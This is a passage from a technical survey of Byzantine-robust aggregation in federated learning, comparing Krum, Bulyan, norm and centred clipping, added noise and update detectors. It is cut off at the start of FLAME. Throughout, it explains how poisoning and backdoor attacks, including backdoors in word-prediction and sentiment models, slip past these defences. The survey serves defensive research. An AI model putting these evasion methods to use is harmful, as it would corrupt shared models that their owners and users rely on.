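Blanchard and colleagues proved that no weighted average is robust, and proposed selecting one client's update instead. They first ruled out the obvious rule of picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, because two colluding clients can defeat it. In the example, one of them sends 100 and the other sends 17.53, which makes 17.53 the mean of all seven values. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks 17.53.

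Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates when it scores each client. (Its name comes from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.)

1. For each client $i$, compute the squared distance from its update to every other update.
2. Add up the $n - f - 2$ smallest of these distances to get the score $s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \|x_i - x_j\|^2$, where $i \to j$ means that $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$.
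3. Take the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and discard the rest.

In the example, each client's score uses 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours. Under the loud attack, each update of 100 has only one close neighbour, the other 100, so its score is about 19,500. The two updates of 1.0 each score 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the lowest score, so the server uses 1.0.

Krum takes on the order of $n^2(d + \log n)$ operations, because the server compares every pair of the $n$ updates, each with $d$ entries. This is trivial with ten airlines, but with 1,000 cars the server must compute about half a million distances per round, between vectors that may have millions of entries.

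Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, where $n$ is the number of clients in a round and $f$ is the number of malicious ones. Seven clients can include two malicious ones, ten can include three and 100 can include 48. In the driving simulation by Garg and colleagues, a round of ten clients exceeds this limit only if it includes all four malicious clients. The chance of at least one such round in 30 rounds is about 7%.

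There is another condition, which is harder to meet. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ the typical distance of an honest client's gradient from it. Krum needs

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

For seven clients with two malicious, $\eta$ is 7.35, so the noise in the honest clients' updates must be less than about a seventh of the gradient. The example narrowly meets this condition: the honest values have a standard deviation of 0.11, which makes the left side 0.84, compared with a mean of 1.04. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, $\eta$ is 36. Clients can reduce the noise by using larger batches of data, but as training converges, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise does not, so the condition eventually fails.

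Blanchard and colleagues prove that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, but they don't prove that the model is accurate there. They note that malicious clients can use the noise in that region to bias the server's choice. The theorem also requires a loss with three continuous derivatives. Squared error can meet this requirement, but absolute error can't because it has a kink at zero.

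### Multi-Krum

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, whereas Multi-Krum keeps $m$ updates and averages them. The original version of Multi-Krum runs Krum, removes the winner and repeats $m$ times. It needs $n - m > 2f + 2$, which fails even for $m = 1$ in the seven-client example. A simpler version scores the clients once and averages the $m$ best updates. With $m = n - f = 5$, it keeps exactly the five honest updates under the loud attack and returns 1.04.

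In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the simpler version is robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that it is, as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. They measure a rule $F$ by its worst case. If $H$ is the set of honest clients and $\bar{x}_H$ the mean of their updates, the robustness coefficient is

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_H\|^2}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|x_i - \bar{x}_H\|^2}$$

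The numerator is the squared error of the rule, and the denominator is the variance of the honest updates. The supremum runs over all possible updates and all choices of which $n - f$ clients are honest. A lower coefficient is better. Their formulas give these bounds:

| Rule | 7 clients, 2 malicious | 100 clients, 10 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | At least 0.67 | At least 0.125 |
| Krum | 1.5 to 9.7 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
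| Multi-Krum, keeping $n - f$ | 2.7 to 7.1 | 0.5 to 2.6 |

The ranges overlap, so the theory does not yet prove that Multi-Krum is better than Krum, although Bareilles and colleagues list several experiments in which Multi-Krum did better. When few clients are malicious, Multi-Krum's upper bound improves on Krum's only if the server averages more than about 17% of the updates.

The bound that applies to every aggregation rule matters most for safety. Its square root gives a lower limit on the worst-case distance between a rule's result and the honest mean. This limit is 0.82 honest standard deviations with two malicious clients out of seven, and 0.35 with 10 out of 100. These rules can stop an attacker from moving the result far outside the honest spread, but no rule of this kind can guarantee that an attacker won't shift it within that spread.

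### Bulyan

Krum's score sums squared differences over all parameters, so a large error in one parameter can go undetected. If each of a million parameters varies between honest clients with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an honest update typically lies $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}\,\sigma = 1{,}000\,\sigma$ from the mean. A malicious update that matches the mean everywhere except in one parameter could be off by 1,000 standard deviations there and be no farther from the mean than a typical honest update.

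*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes this weakness and proposes Bulyan, which adds a check on each parameter:

1. Run Krum repeatedly, moving the winner into a selection each time, until the selection holds $n - 2f$ updates.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values and average the $n - 4f$ values closest to it.

This cuts the attacker's leeway in a single parameter from the order of $\sqrt{d}$ to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, but Bulyan needs $n \geq 4f + 3$, so fewer than a quarter of the clients can be malicious. With eleven clients, two of them malicious, it selects seven updates and averages three values per parameter. With seven clients it can handle only one malicious client. It cannot run on the example, which has two, because it would have to average −1 values per parameter. It would also struggle in the simulation by Garg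 and colleagues, because it can handle only one malicious client in a round of ten, and about a quarter of the rounds contain more.

Discarding updates also slows learning. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) proved that a variant called Multi-Bulyan learns at $(n - f)/n$ of the speed of plain averaging, so with 10% malicious clients, learning would be about 10% slower.

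### The loud and subtle attacks compared

| Rule | Most malicious clients allowed out of 7 | Loud attack (two send 100) | Subtle attack (two send 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 29.3 | 1.0 |
| Median | 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, two cut from each end | 2 | 1.1 | 0.967 |
| Geometric median | 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | 2 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Bulyan | 1 | Cannot run | Cannot run |

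All the robust rules that can run stop the loud attack, but none of them does better than the mean against the subtle one. The median matches the mean, while the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum end up further from 1.04.

The trimmed mean cuts two of the three values of 0.9 and the two highest values, the honest 1.1 and 1.2, which leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Krum does worst because it favours updates that are close to others. The three updates of 0.9 are identical, so each scores 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, which is lower and therefore better than the 0.02 of the updates at 1.0. The server then gives all the weight to 0.9, the lowest value in the honest range. In a plain mean, the two malicious clients would have had only two-sevenths of the weight.

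### Why attacks inside the honest spread succeed

The effect does not depend on the small size of the example. Suppose 100 clients take part, 20 are malicious and the honest values of a parameter are normally distributed. If the malicious clients all send minus one million, the median falls by 0.32 honest standard deviations. If they instead send a value only 0.29 standard deviations below the honest mean, about 31 honest clients are already below that point. The 20 malicious clients bring the count to 51, so the malicious value becomes the median. This inconspicuous value therefore moves the median almost as far as the extreme one. The same attack would move the mean by only 0.06 standard deviations, a fifth as much.

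A shift of 0.29 standard deviations is small in one round, but the malicious shift can point the same way every round, while the noise in honest updates varies and mostly cancels out. The model drifts until the honest updates, pulling it back towards a lower loss, balance the shift, so training settles away from the minimum.

Multi-Krum can even reverse the direction of an update. In a proof, Bareilles and colleagues use an example with seven clients. Two honest clients send −1, three send 0, and two malicious clients send 0.99. The honest mean is −0.4. Because the malicious updates are slightly closer to the group at 0 than the −1s are, the server discards the −1s as outliers and averages the remaining five updates, which gives about +0.4. The honest updates it discards are the unusual ones, which becomes a larger problem when honest clients hold different data.

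Poisoning confined to one label region may well shift an update no more than honest updates differ from one another. Suppose a car has 1,000 frames and a steering model trained on squared error, with a root-mean-square error of 3 degrees. Random variation in the frames moves the car's gradient by a typical distance of $2 \times 3/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.19$, measured in units of the typical length of $\nabla_w \hat{y}$. Shifting the labels of 20 sharp-bend frames by 5 degrees moves it by at most $2 \times 5 \times 20/1000 = 0.20$. This is about as large as the noise in an honest update, which would be present even if all the cars drove the same roads. These figures are calculated estimates for a single gradient step.

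### The attacks of 2018 to 2021

Yin and colleagues warned in 2018 that malicious values of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) exploited Krum's preference for close neighbours. An attacker controlling a tiny fraction of the clients could very probably get Krum to select a backdoored model, and Multi-Krum was similarly vulnerable. The paper also criticises the proofs for assuming identically distributed data on every client, which is false in federated learning.

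*Fall of Empires* (2019) showed that an aggregation rule can keep the aggregate close to the honest updates and still send the model the wrong way. Its toy example has three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious ones of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Against Krum, all the malicious clients send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number. If the honest updates are noisy enough, these identical vectors near zero have closer neighbours than any honest update, and Krum selects one of them. This does not contradict Krum's guarantee, because the attack needs more noise than the guarantee allows.

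*A Little Is Enough* (2019) turned the small shift into a general method. Earlier defences relied on harmful values being far from the mean. The attacker instead measures the shift in standard deviations of the honest updates and looks for the largest one that the server will not detect. The attack also gets past Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean, because the same values work against both.

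Fang et al. instead designed adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the rule that the server uses, such as Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) that these attacks have no noticeable effect if the attacker does not know the rule.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced two attacks that do not need this knowledge, Min-Max and Min-Sum. In both, the attacker starts from the average of some honest updates, picks a harmful direction and moves as far in that direction as a distance limit allows. Under Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Under Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may be no larger than the largest such sum for an honest update. In the seven-client example, the honest values span 0.3, so a Min-Max attacker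 who wants to lower the parameter sends 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is the subtle attack in the table. Min-Sum would allow a value as low as 0.88.

They compared the attacks on the AlexNet image network, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could not see the honest clients' updates. The attack by Fang et al. reduced accuracy by 11.8% and A Little Is Enough by 30.0%. The new attacks reduced it by 44.5% when the attacker did not know the server's rule and by 45.6% when the attacker did, so keeping the rule secret gave almost no protection against them. All these results are for classifiers.

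### What 2025 and 2026 added

The attacks up to 2021 mostly assume that malicious clients coordinate. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, removed that assumption. In their scenario, malware infects many devices, and each one builds its own malicious update without contacting the others or knowing the server's rule. The difficulty is to work out how large a deviation will pass as normal without seeing any other client's update. XFED estimates this from the global models that the server sends out:

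1. Train honestly on the local data to get a vector $\phi$.
2. For each parameter, list how much the global model has changed between successive rounds, and compute the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of those changes.
3. Form the vector $s = \text{median} + \lambda \cdot \text{MAD}$, with $\lambda = 4$ in the main experiments, and take its length $\mu = \|s\|$.
4. Send $\phi - \mu\,\phi/\|\phi\|$, which is the honest vector pushed back along its own direction by a distance $\mu$.

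The reasoning is that once training has settled, the distance between successive global models is similar to the distance between honest clients.

Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six classification datasets. On CIFAR-10 they used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 255 rounds. The percentages below are the accuracy without an attack minus the accuracy losses they report. XFED refers to the version of the attack described above.

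| Rule | No attack | XFED | Fang et al. | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.5 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 47.6 | 64.5 | 63.0 |
| Median | 82.4 | 56.3 | 47.8 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | 29.2 | 28.0 | 41.9 | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6 | 59.6 | 69.0 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

XFED reduced accuracy under plain averaging to 10%, the same as random guessing with ten classes. The median and Multi-Krum kept accuracy above 55%, but it still fell by more than 20 points. Against Min-Max, plain averaging did at least as well as all three robust rules, as in the seven-client example. The trimmed mean was also worse than plain averaging against A Little Is Enough. Even without an attack, the robust rules lowered accuracy by four to six points.

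These results are strong evidence that the rules fail against subtle attacks on classifiers, because the training data were identically distributed across clients, as the guarantees assume. They are weaker evidence about which attack does the most damage. XFED did more damage than Min-Max in every row, but the attack by Fang et al., in which the attacker had the advantage of knowing the server's rule, did slightly more than XFED against the trimmed mean and clearly more against the median. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found the Fang et al. attack much weaker than their own. In two of the paper's eight combinations of dataset and model, 11 of the 12 figures for Fang et al., A Little Is Enough and Min-Max under these four rules are identical to two decimals, which looks like a copying error. The CIFAR-10 figures are unaffected. Raj and colleagues observe that defences are hard to compare because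 studies use different datasets, attack settings and metrics.

With XFED, an attacker doesn't have to coordinate the malicious clients but still has to infect them, and infecting 20% of a large car fleet is unrealistic.

*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) also tries to repair Krum, by running it separately on each layer of the network and joining the results. The server may therefore take one layer from one client and the next layer from another. The reason for this change is that layers differ greatly in size. In one of the paper's image networks, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer about 600, so standard Krum's distances depend almost entirely on the dense layer. The method also replaces Euclidean distance with cosine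 distance, which compares only the directions of updates, and clips long updates to the median length.

They argue that working layer by layer also tightens Krum's guarantee, because the noise term grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and each layer has fewer parameters than the whole network. But the guarantee depends on the ratio of the noise term to the length of the gradient, and each layer's gradient is also shorter than the whole gradient, so the theoretical gain is less certain than they suggest.

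The largest reported accuracy gain, 16%, comes from a run with no attackers. The task was to recognise smiles in photographs, and each client held pictures of one celebrity. Krum's average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.5%. Layer-wise selection alone gave 71.2%, slightly worse than ordinary Krum, while cosine distance with clipping gave 87.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from changing the distance measure. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, layer-wise selection raised accuracy from 84.4% to 86.5%, and cosine distance alone lowered it to 83.6%.

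García-Márquez and colleagues also report that their method outperforms the original rules under attack, with accuracy close to that of the runs without attackers. However, they tested it against random label flipping, in which malicious clients train on random labels and so send nearly random updates. This is much closer to the loud attack than to Min-Max. Their comparison rules are also weaker than a reader would expect from the names. Their formula for Bulyan averages the five updates with the best Krum scores but omits the check on each parameter, which makes it Multi-Krum. Their "GeoMed" picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues had shown two colluding clients can defeat.

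## Limiting how far one client can move the model

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum discard some honest updates to keep extreme ones out. Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones, so no client can move the model further than a set distance in one round.

1. The server measures the length of each client's update, $\|\Delta_k\|$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
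2. If the length exceeds a bound $C$, the server scales the update down to length $C$ and leaves its direction unchanged.
3. The server averages the $n$ resulting updates with equal weights.

$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \tilde{\Delta}_k$$

With unequal weights, a client could regain its influence by overstating how many examples it has.

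The earlier example had nine honest updates of +0.1 and a malicious one of −10.9. A bound of $C = 0.1$ shrinks the malicious update to −0.1, so the model moves by +0.08 instead of −1.

The server could also discard updates longer than $C$ instead of shortening them. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, assume that the attacker knows $C$ and always keeps its updates just within it, in which case discarding and shortening have the same effect on the attack.

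### The most that malicious clients can do

Suppose $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious, and call that set $M$. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so their joint contribution is at most

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in M} \tilde{\Delta}_k\right\| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in M} \|\tilde{\Delta}_k\| \le \frac{mC}{n}$$

The malicious clients reach this limit by all sending updates of length $C$ in the same direction. With $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $C = 1$, they can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. Over 500 rounds, they can move it by up to 50 if their updates always have the same direction and nothing counteracts them. That is 50 times the length of the longest update the server accepts from any client, though the effect on the steering angle depends on the network.

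The clipping bound holds even in a round where most clients are malicious, whereas the median and Krum then guarantee nothing. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tested this with 20 clients, 5 of them malicious, and drew 4 per round, so at least half of the clients drawn were malicious in about one round in four. On CIFAR-10, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median both failed against one of the four attacks when used without clipping. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) clips the aggregate itself to limit the damage in such rounds.

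Clipping does not limit the number of malicious clients. *MPAF* (2022) reports that an attacker with many fake clients still lowered the accuracy of a clothing classifier when the server used both clipping and the trimmed mean.

### What pushes back

If a poisoned update makes the model do badly on data that honest clients hold, their training on that data moves the model the other way. Few honest clients hold data from a rare label region, so this correction is weaker there.

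A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $\theta$ be the model's offset in one region, where 0 is correct, and suppose that it can change without affecting other regions. Ten malicious clients each send +1. Each of the 90 honest clients has a share $p$ of its frames in the region and sends $-p\,\theta$. The offset then changes as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1 - 0.9\,p\,\theta_t$$

and stops growing at $0.1/(0.9\,p)$.

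| Share of honest frames in the region | Offset after 500 rounds | Offset at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 111 |
| None | 50 | Never |

The table assumes that all honest clients see the region equally often. If only $h$ of them see it, clipping also limits their combined correction, to $hC/n$. When $h$ is smaller than $m$, the attackers' push exceeds the largest possible correction, and the offset keeps growing however wrong the model becomes. This would happen in a fleet with ten malicious cars and only eight honest ones that ever drive hairpin bends. Real networks share parameters between regions, so updates from cars that never see a hairpin also counteract part of the change, and the drift would probably be smaller than these figures.

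### Clipping around the previous aggregate

Norm clipping limits each update's distance from zero, which allows an attacker too much influence when honest updates are close together. In the seven-client example, the honest clients sent values between 0.9 and 1.2, so $C$ must be at least 1.2 to leave their updates unchanged. If the two malicious clients send −100, their updates are clipped to −1.2 each, and the average falls to 0.4, well below the honest mean of 1.04.

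Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping, which measures each update's distance from a centre $v$ and shortens only the part beyond a radius $\tau$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

By default, $v$ is the previous round's aggregate. If that was 1.0 and $\tau = 0.2$, all the honest updates in the example are within the radius, the two malicious ones count as 0.8 each, and the result is 0.97.

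The second part of the method is momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, $m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i$, instead of the latest gradient $g_i$. With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages roughly the last ten gradients and cuts the variance of honest updates about tenfold, which makes a steady malicious push harder to disguise as noise. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that any rule that ignores clients' earlier updates, as the median and Krum do, can leave an error that never vanishes, however long training runs. Momentum works better for ten airlines that take part in every round than for a fleet of cars in which the server selects each car once in a thousand rounds.

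Centred clipping has a guarantee for up to 10% malicious clients, but the bound is very loose. At 10%, it allows the result to be about $20\rho$ from the honest mean, where $\rho$ is the typical distance between two honest updates. The method did much better in experiments. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the attack from A Little Is Enough stayed very close to that of training without attackers. In another test, with no attackers but with each digit half as common as the one before, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum learned only the two most common digits, while centred clipping was unaffected. Clipping has an advantage for rare label regions because it shortens unusual updates without discarding them.

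Researchers have since found ways around this defence. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses the aggregate the server sends out and cut image classifiers' accuracy by up to 33%. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimised attack that defeated the defence.

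Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, explain part of the weakness. They prove that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss over the clients' updates, so a distant update always keeps some pull. Suppose the server starts from the exact honest mean, a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious, and honest updates lie a distance $G$ from their mean. With the radius that the theory recommends, $\tau = G\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$, malicious clients who all push the same way move the result in the first step by

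$$\delta\,\tau = G\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

At 10% malicious clients this is $0.3\,G$. The more honest clients differ, the larger $G$ becomes, and the bias accumulates over rounds.

Their alternative ignores every update beyond the radius, including those from honest clients. Distant outliers then have no effect, but an attacker who knows the radius can send updates just inside it and gain nearly the same $0.3\,G$ in that step.

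### Adding noise

Some servers also add random noise to the clipped average. This method comes from differential privacy, which hides whether any one client took part. Privacy takes a lot of noise, but Sun and colleagues combined clipping with only a small amount, an approach known as weak differential privacy. On handwritten digits, a clipping bound of 5 did not stop their backdoor by itself, but adding noise weakened it with little loss of accuracy. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while its figure gives 0.025 as the standard deviation, so the actual standard deviation could be 0.16 or 0.025.

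Noise cannot cancel malicious updates that keep pushing the model in the same direction. Along any one direction, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each round moves the model by about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, because its steps partly cancel. For $\sigma = 0.025$ and 500 rounds that is 0.56, compared with 50 for the ten malicious clients above. Where noise helps, it probably works by disturbing the exact parameter values that a backdoor relies on.

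Clipping and noise work less well on text models. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded 60 to 70% of the time after clipping, and adding noise lowered the first two to 57% and 55%. In a sentiment classifier, the backdoor succeeded 43% of the time with clipping alone and 35% with added noise. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that clipping and noise strong enough to stop its word-prediction backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

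### Choosing the bound, and who pays for a tight one

Sun and colleagues tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10 on update length in a setting where 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. They gave no method for choosing the bound, and a value that works for one task does not transfer to another. *FTA* (2023) set the bound each round by dropping the longest and shortest updates and averaging the lengths of the rest. This worked against earlier backdoors on images of clothing, where honest updates had a length of about 0.3 in round 10, but failed on handwriting, where honest updates had a length of 1.2 and the bound was too loose.

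A fixed bound also leaves an attacker more room when the server lowers the learning rate, because honest updates shrink. *SparseFed* (2021) therefore lowers the bound in proportion to the learning rate. FLAME, which also filters clients, instead uses the median length of the clients' updates as the bound, and FLTrust rescales updates to the length of one that the server computes on trusted data.

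*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies clipping as a first step before a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. Its experiments used handwritten digits, with three malicious clients and ten honest ones whose data differed greatly. A fixed bound of 2 worked when the malicious clients reversed their updates but failed completely when they trained on flipped labels. The paper also proves that no fixed bound preserves the robust rule's guarantee. When all honest clients send the same update, a robust rule must return exactly that update, but clipping shortens it if it is longer than the bound $C$.

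Adaptive robust clipping sorts the updates by length, takes the $k = \lfloor 2(f/n)(n-f) \rfloor$ longest of the $n$ updates, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients to tolerate, and shortens them to the length of the next longest. It keeps a guarantee, though a somewhat weaker one, and improved accuracy most when clients' data differed greatly. For 100 clients and $f = 10$, $k$ is 18. At most ten of those 18 updates are malicious, so the server shortens at least eight honest ones every round.

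Those eight are likely to come from clients with unusual data. Suppose most cars send updates of length 1, and a car from a mountain district sends one of length 4 because the model still steers badly on hairpin bends. A bound of 1 cuts that car's influence to a quarter. The server cannot tell from the length alone whether the car is malicious or drives in the mountains.

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) measured how bounding updates affects overall accuracy in a network of 60 clients that average with their neighbours instead of through a server. A bound of 0.25 reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to 40% but also lowered accuracy a lot. Bounds of 0.5 and 1 lowered accuracy less, but the backdoor came close to full success.

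### The dispute over rare inputs

The case for clipping rests largely on 2019 experiments by Sun and colleagues. They used digits written by 3,383 people, with one client per writer and 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In the basic attack, a malicious client trained a backdoored model and multiplied its update by 30 to outweigh the other clients' updates. In the version designed for clipping, the client limited its training so that the multiplied update had a length of at most $C$.

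With one malicious client in every round, clipping bounds of 3, 5 and 10 let that client move the model by up to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. The attack failed at 0.1 but not at 0.17. It also became weaker when less than 1% of all clients were malicious, and when it targeted images from more writers. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled images of the targeted kind, and training on these helped repair the model. The paper concluded that clipping considerably limits known backdoors, but left open whether an attacker could do better by planning over many rounds.

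Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded in *Attack of the Tails* with backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely have. For example, they took a dataset with no Southwest Airlines planes and added photographs of them labelled as trucks. The malicious client mixed these with ordinary images because the backdoor was weak when it used too few rare images or only rare images. In the stronger version of the attack, the client repeatedly pulled its model back to within the allowed distance of the global model during training, so the server did not clip its update.

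This attack got past clipping, the geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum, even though a malicious client took part in only one round out of ten. A simpler version, in which the client only poisoned its data, also got past clipping, probably by adding a little of the backdoor each time. Noise reduced the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on other images.

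Both papers found that honest data from the targeted inputs weakened the attack. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues varied the amount of this data and found that when honest clients held half of the rare examples, with correct labels, the backdoor was weaker but still fairly strong. A rare label region could easily resemble that case, since one malicious car in ten can supply half of the sharp-bend frames. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) also found that, in text models, a bound loose enough to preserve accuracy barely affected backdoors triggered by rare words.

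*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison, covering many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients and either sent one greatly enlarged update or, over 300 rounds, poisoned their data whenever the server selected them. The figures are the percentage of backdoor inputs that produced the attacker's chosen answer, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

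| Attack | CIFAR-10, averaging | CIFAR-10, clipping | Handwriting, averaging | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single enlarged update | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated, fixed trigger | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Repeated, trigger split between clients | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Repeated, rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Repeated, optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |

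Clipping stopped the attack that used a single large update, but made no useful difference to the repeated attack on rare inputs. This is expected, because the bound $mC/n$ limits how far the attack can move the model in each round, but not the total over many rounds.

### What carries over to regression

These experiments all used image classification, text classification or word prediction, and none used regression. The bound $mC/n$ follows from geometry and holds for any model, but steering would need new measurements of how much error a given distance causes, how strongly honest clients' updates counteract the attack, and which $C$ is practical.

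A rough calculation suggests that clipping would not stop a small regional attack. In the earlier example of a car with 20 mislabelled sharp-bend frames, random variation was typically 0.19 and the poisoning added at most 0.20. Late in training, when the average gradient is close to zero, an honest gradient has a length of about 0.19 and the poisoned one about 0.28, if the two parts are unrelated in direction. The successful bound in the 2019 experiments was 1.5 times the length that 90% of honest updates stayed under. The same ratio here gives a bound of at least 0.285, so the server would not shorten the poisoned update. An attacker who alters the update directly could also enlarge the regional part until the whole update reached the bound.

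## Detecting malicious clients from their updates

Detectors try to identify malicious clients so that the server can ignore them or give them less weight, whereas clipping applies the same limit to every client. A detector reduces each update to a few numbers, compares these across clients or rounds, and flags the clients that stand out.

### Similarity between colluding clients

FoolsGold (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) targets attackers who control several clients. These clients share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do.

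1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_i^t$.
2. For each pair of clients it computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sums point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It also notes each client's highest similarity to any other, $v_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}, \qquad v_i = \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

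3. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble a colluding one.
4. It gives each client the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$ and divides all the weights by the largest.
5. It replaces each weight with $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1, and uses the results to combine the updates.

The last step turns weights below about 0.38 into 0 and weights above about 0.62 into 1. If two colluding cars have a similarity of 0.98 and no honest car has a similarity above 0.3, the colluding cars get a weight of 0 and the honest ones get a weight of 1.

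FoolsGold fails when honest clients resemble one another. Suppose nine honest cars drive similar roads and their updates have similarities of 0.95, while a lone attacker's similarity to them is 0.4. FoolsGold then gives the honest cars a weight of 0 and the attacker a weight of 1. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) also criticise FoolsGold for penalising honest clients with similar data. It failed against most attacks in the traffic-prediction tests by Zhang and colleagues.

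### Principal components of updates

An update with millions of entries is hard to compare with others, so some detectors first compress it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the updates vary most, and the server keeps only each update's position along the first few. If $V_2$ holds the first two directions and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the mean update, client $i$ becomes a point in a plane:

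$$z_i = V_2^\top (\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})$$

In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues proposed applying PCA to the weights of the output neuron for the class under attack and discarding clients that lie apart from the majority. Jebreel and colleagues point out that the server must either know which class is under attack or try every class.

PCA finds the directions in which updates vary most, whether or not the variation is malicious. If 10% of clients are malicious and the attacker shifts their updates by a distance $s$ in one direction, the variance in that direction rises by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times s^2$. If honest updates hardly vary in that direction, $s$ must exceed 3.3 times the standard deviation of honest updates along the second component before the attack can displace that component. A small regional attack would therefore be invisible in the plane of the first two components if honest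 cars differ a lot for other reasons, such as climate or road type.

### Clustering with clipping and noise

FLAME combines detection with the limits on update size described earlier.

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates.
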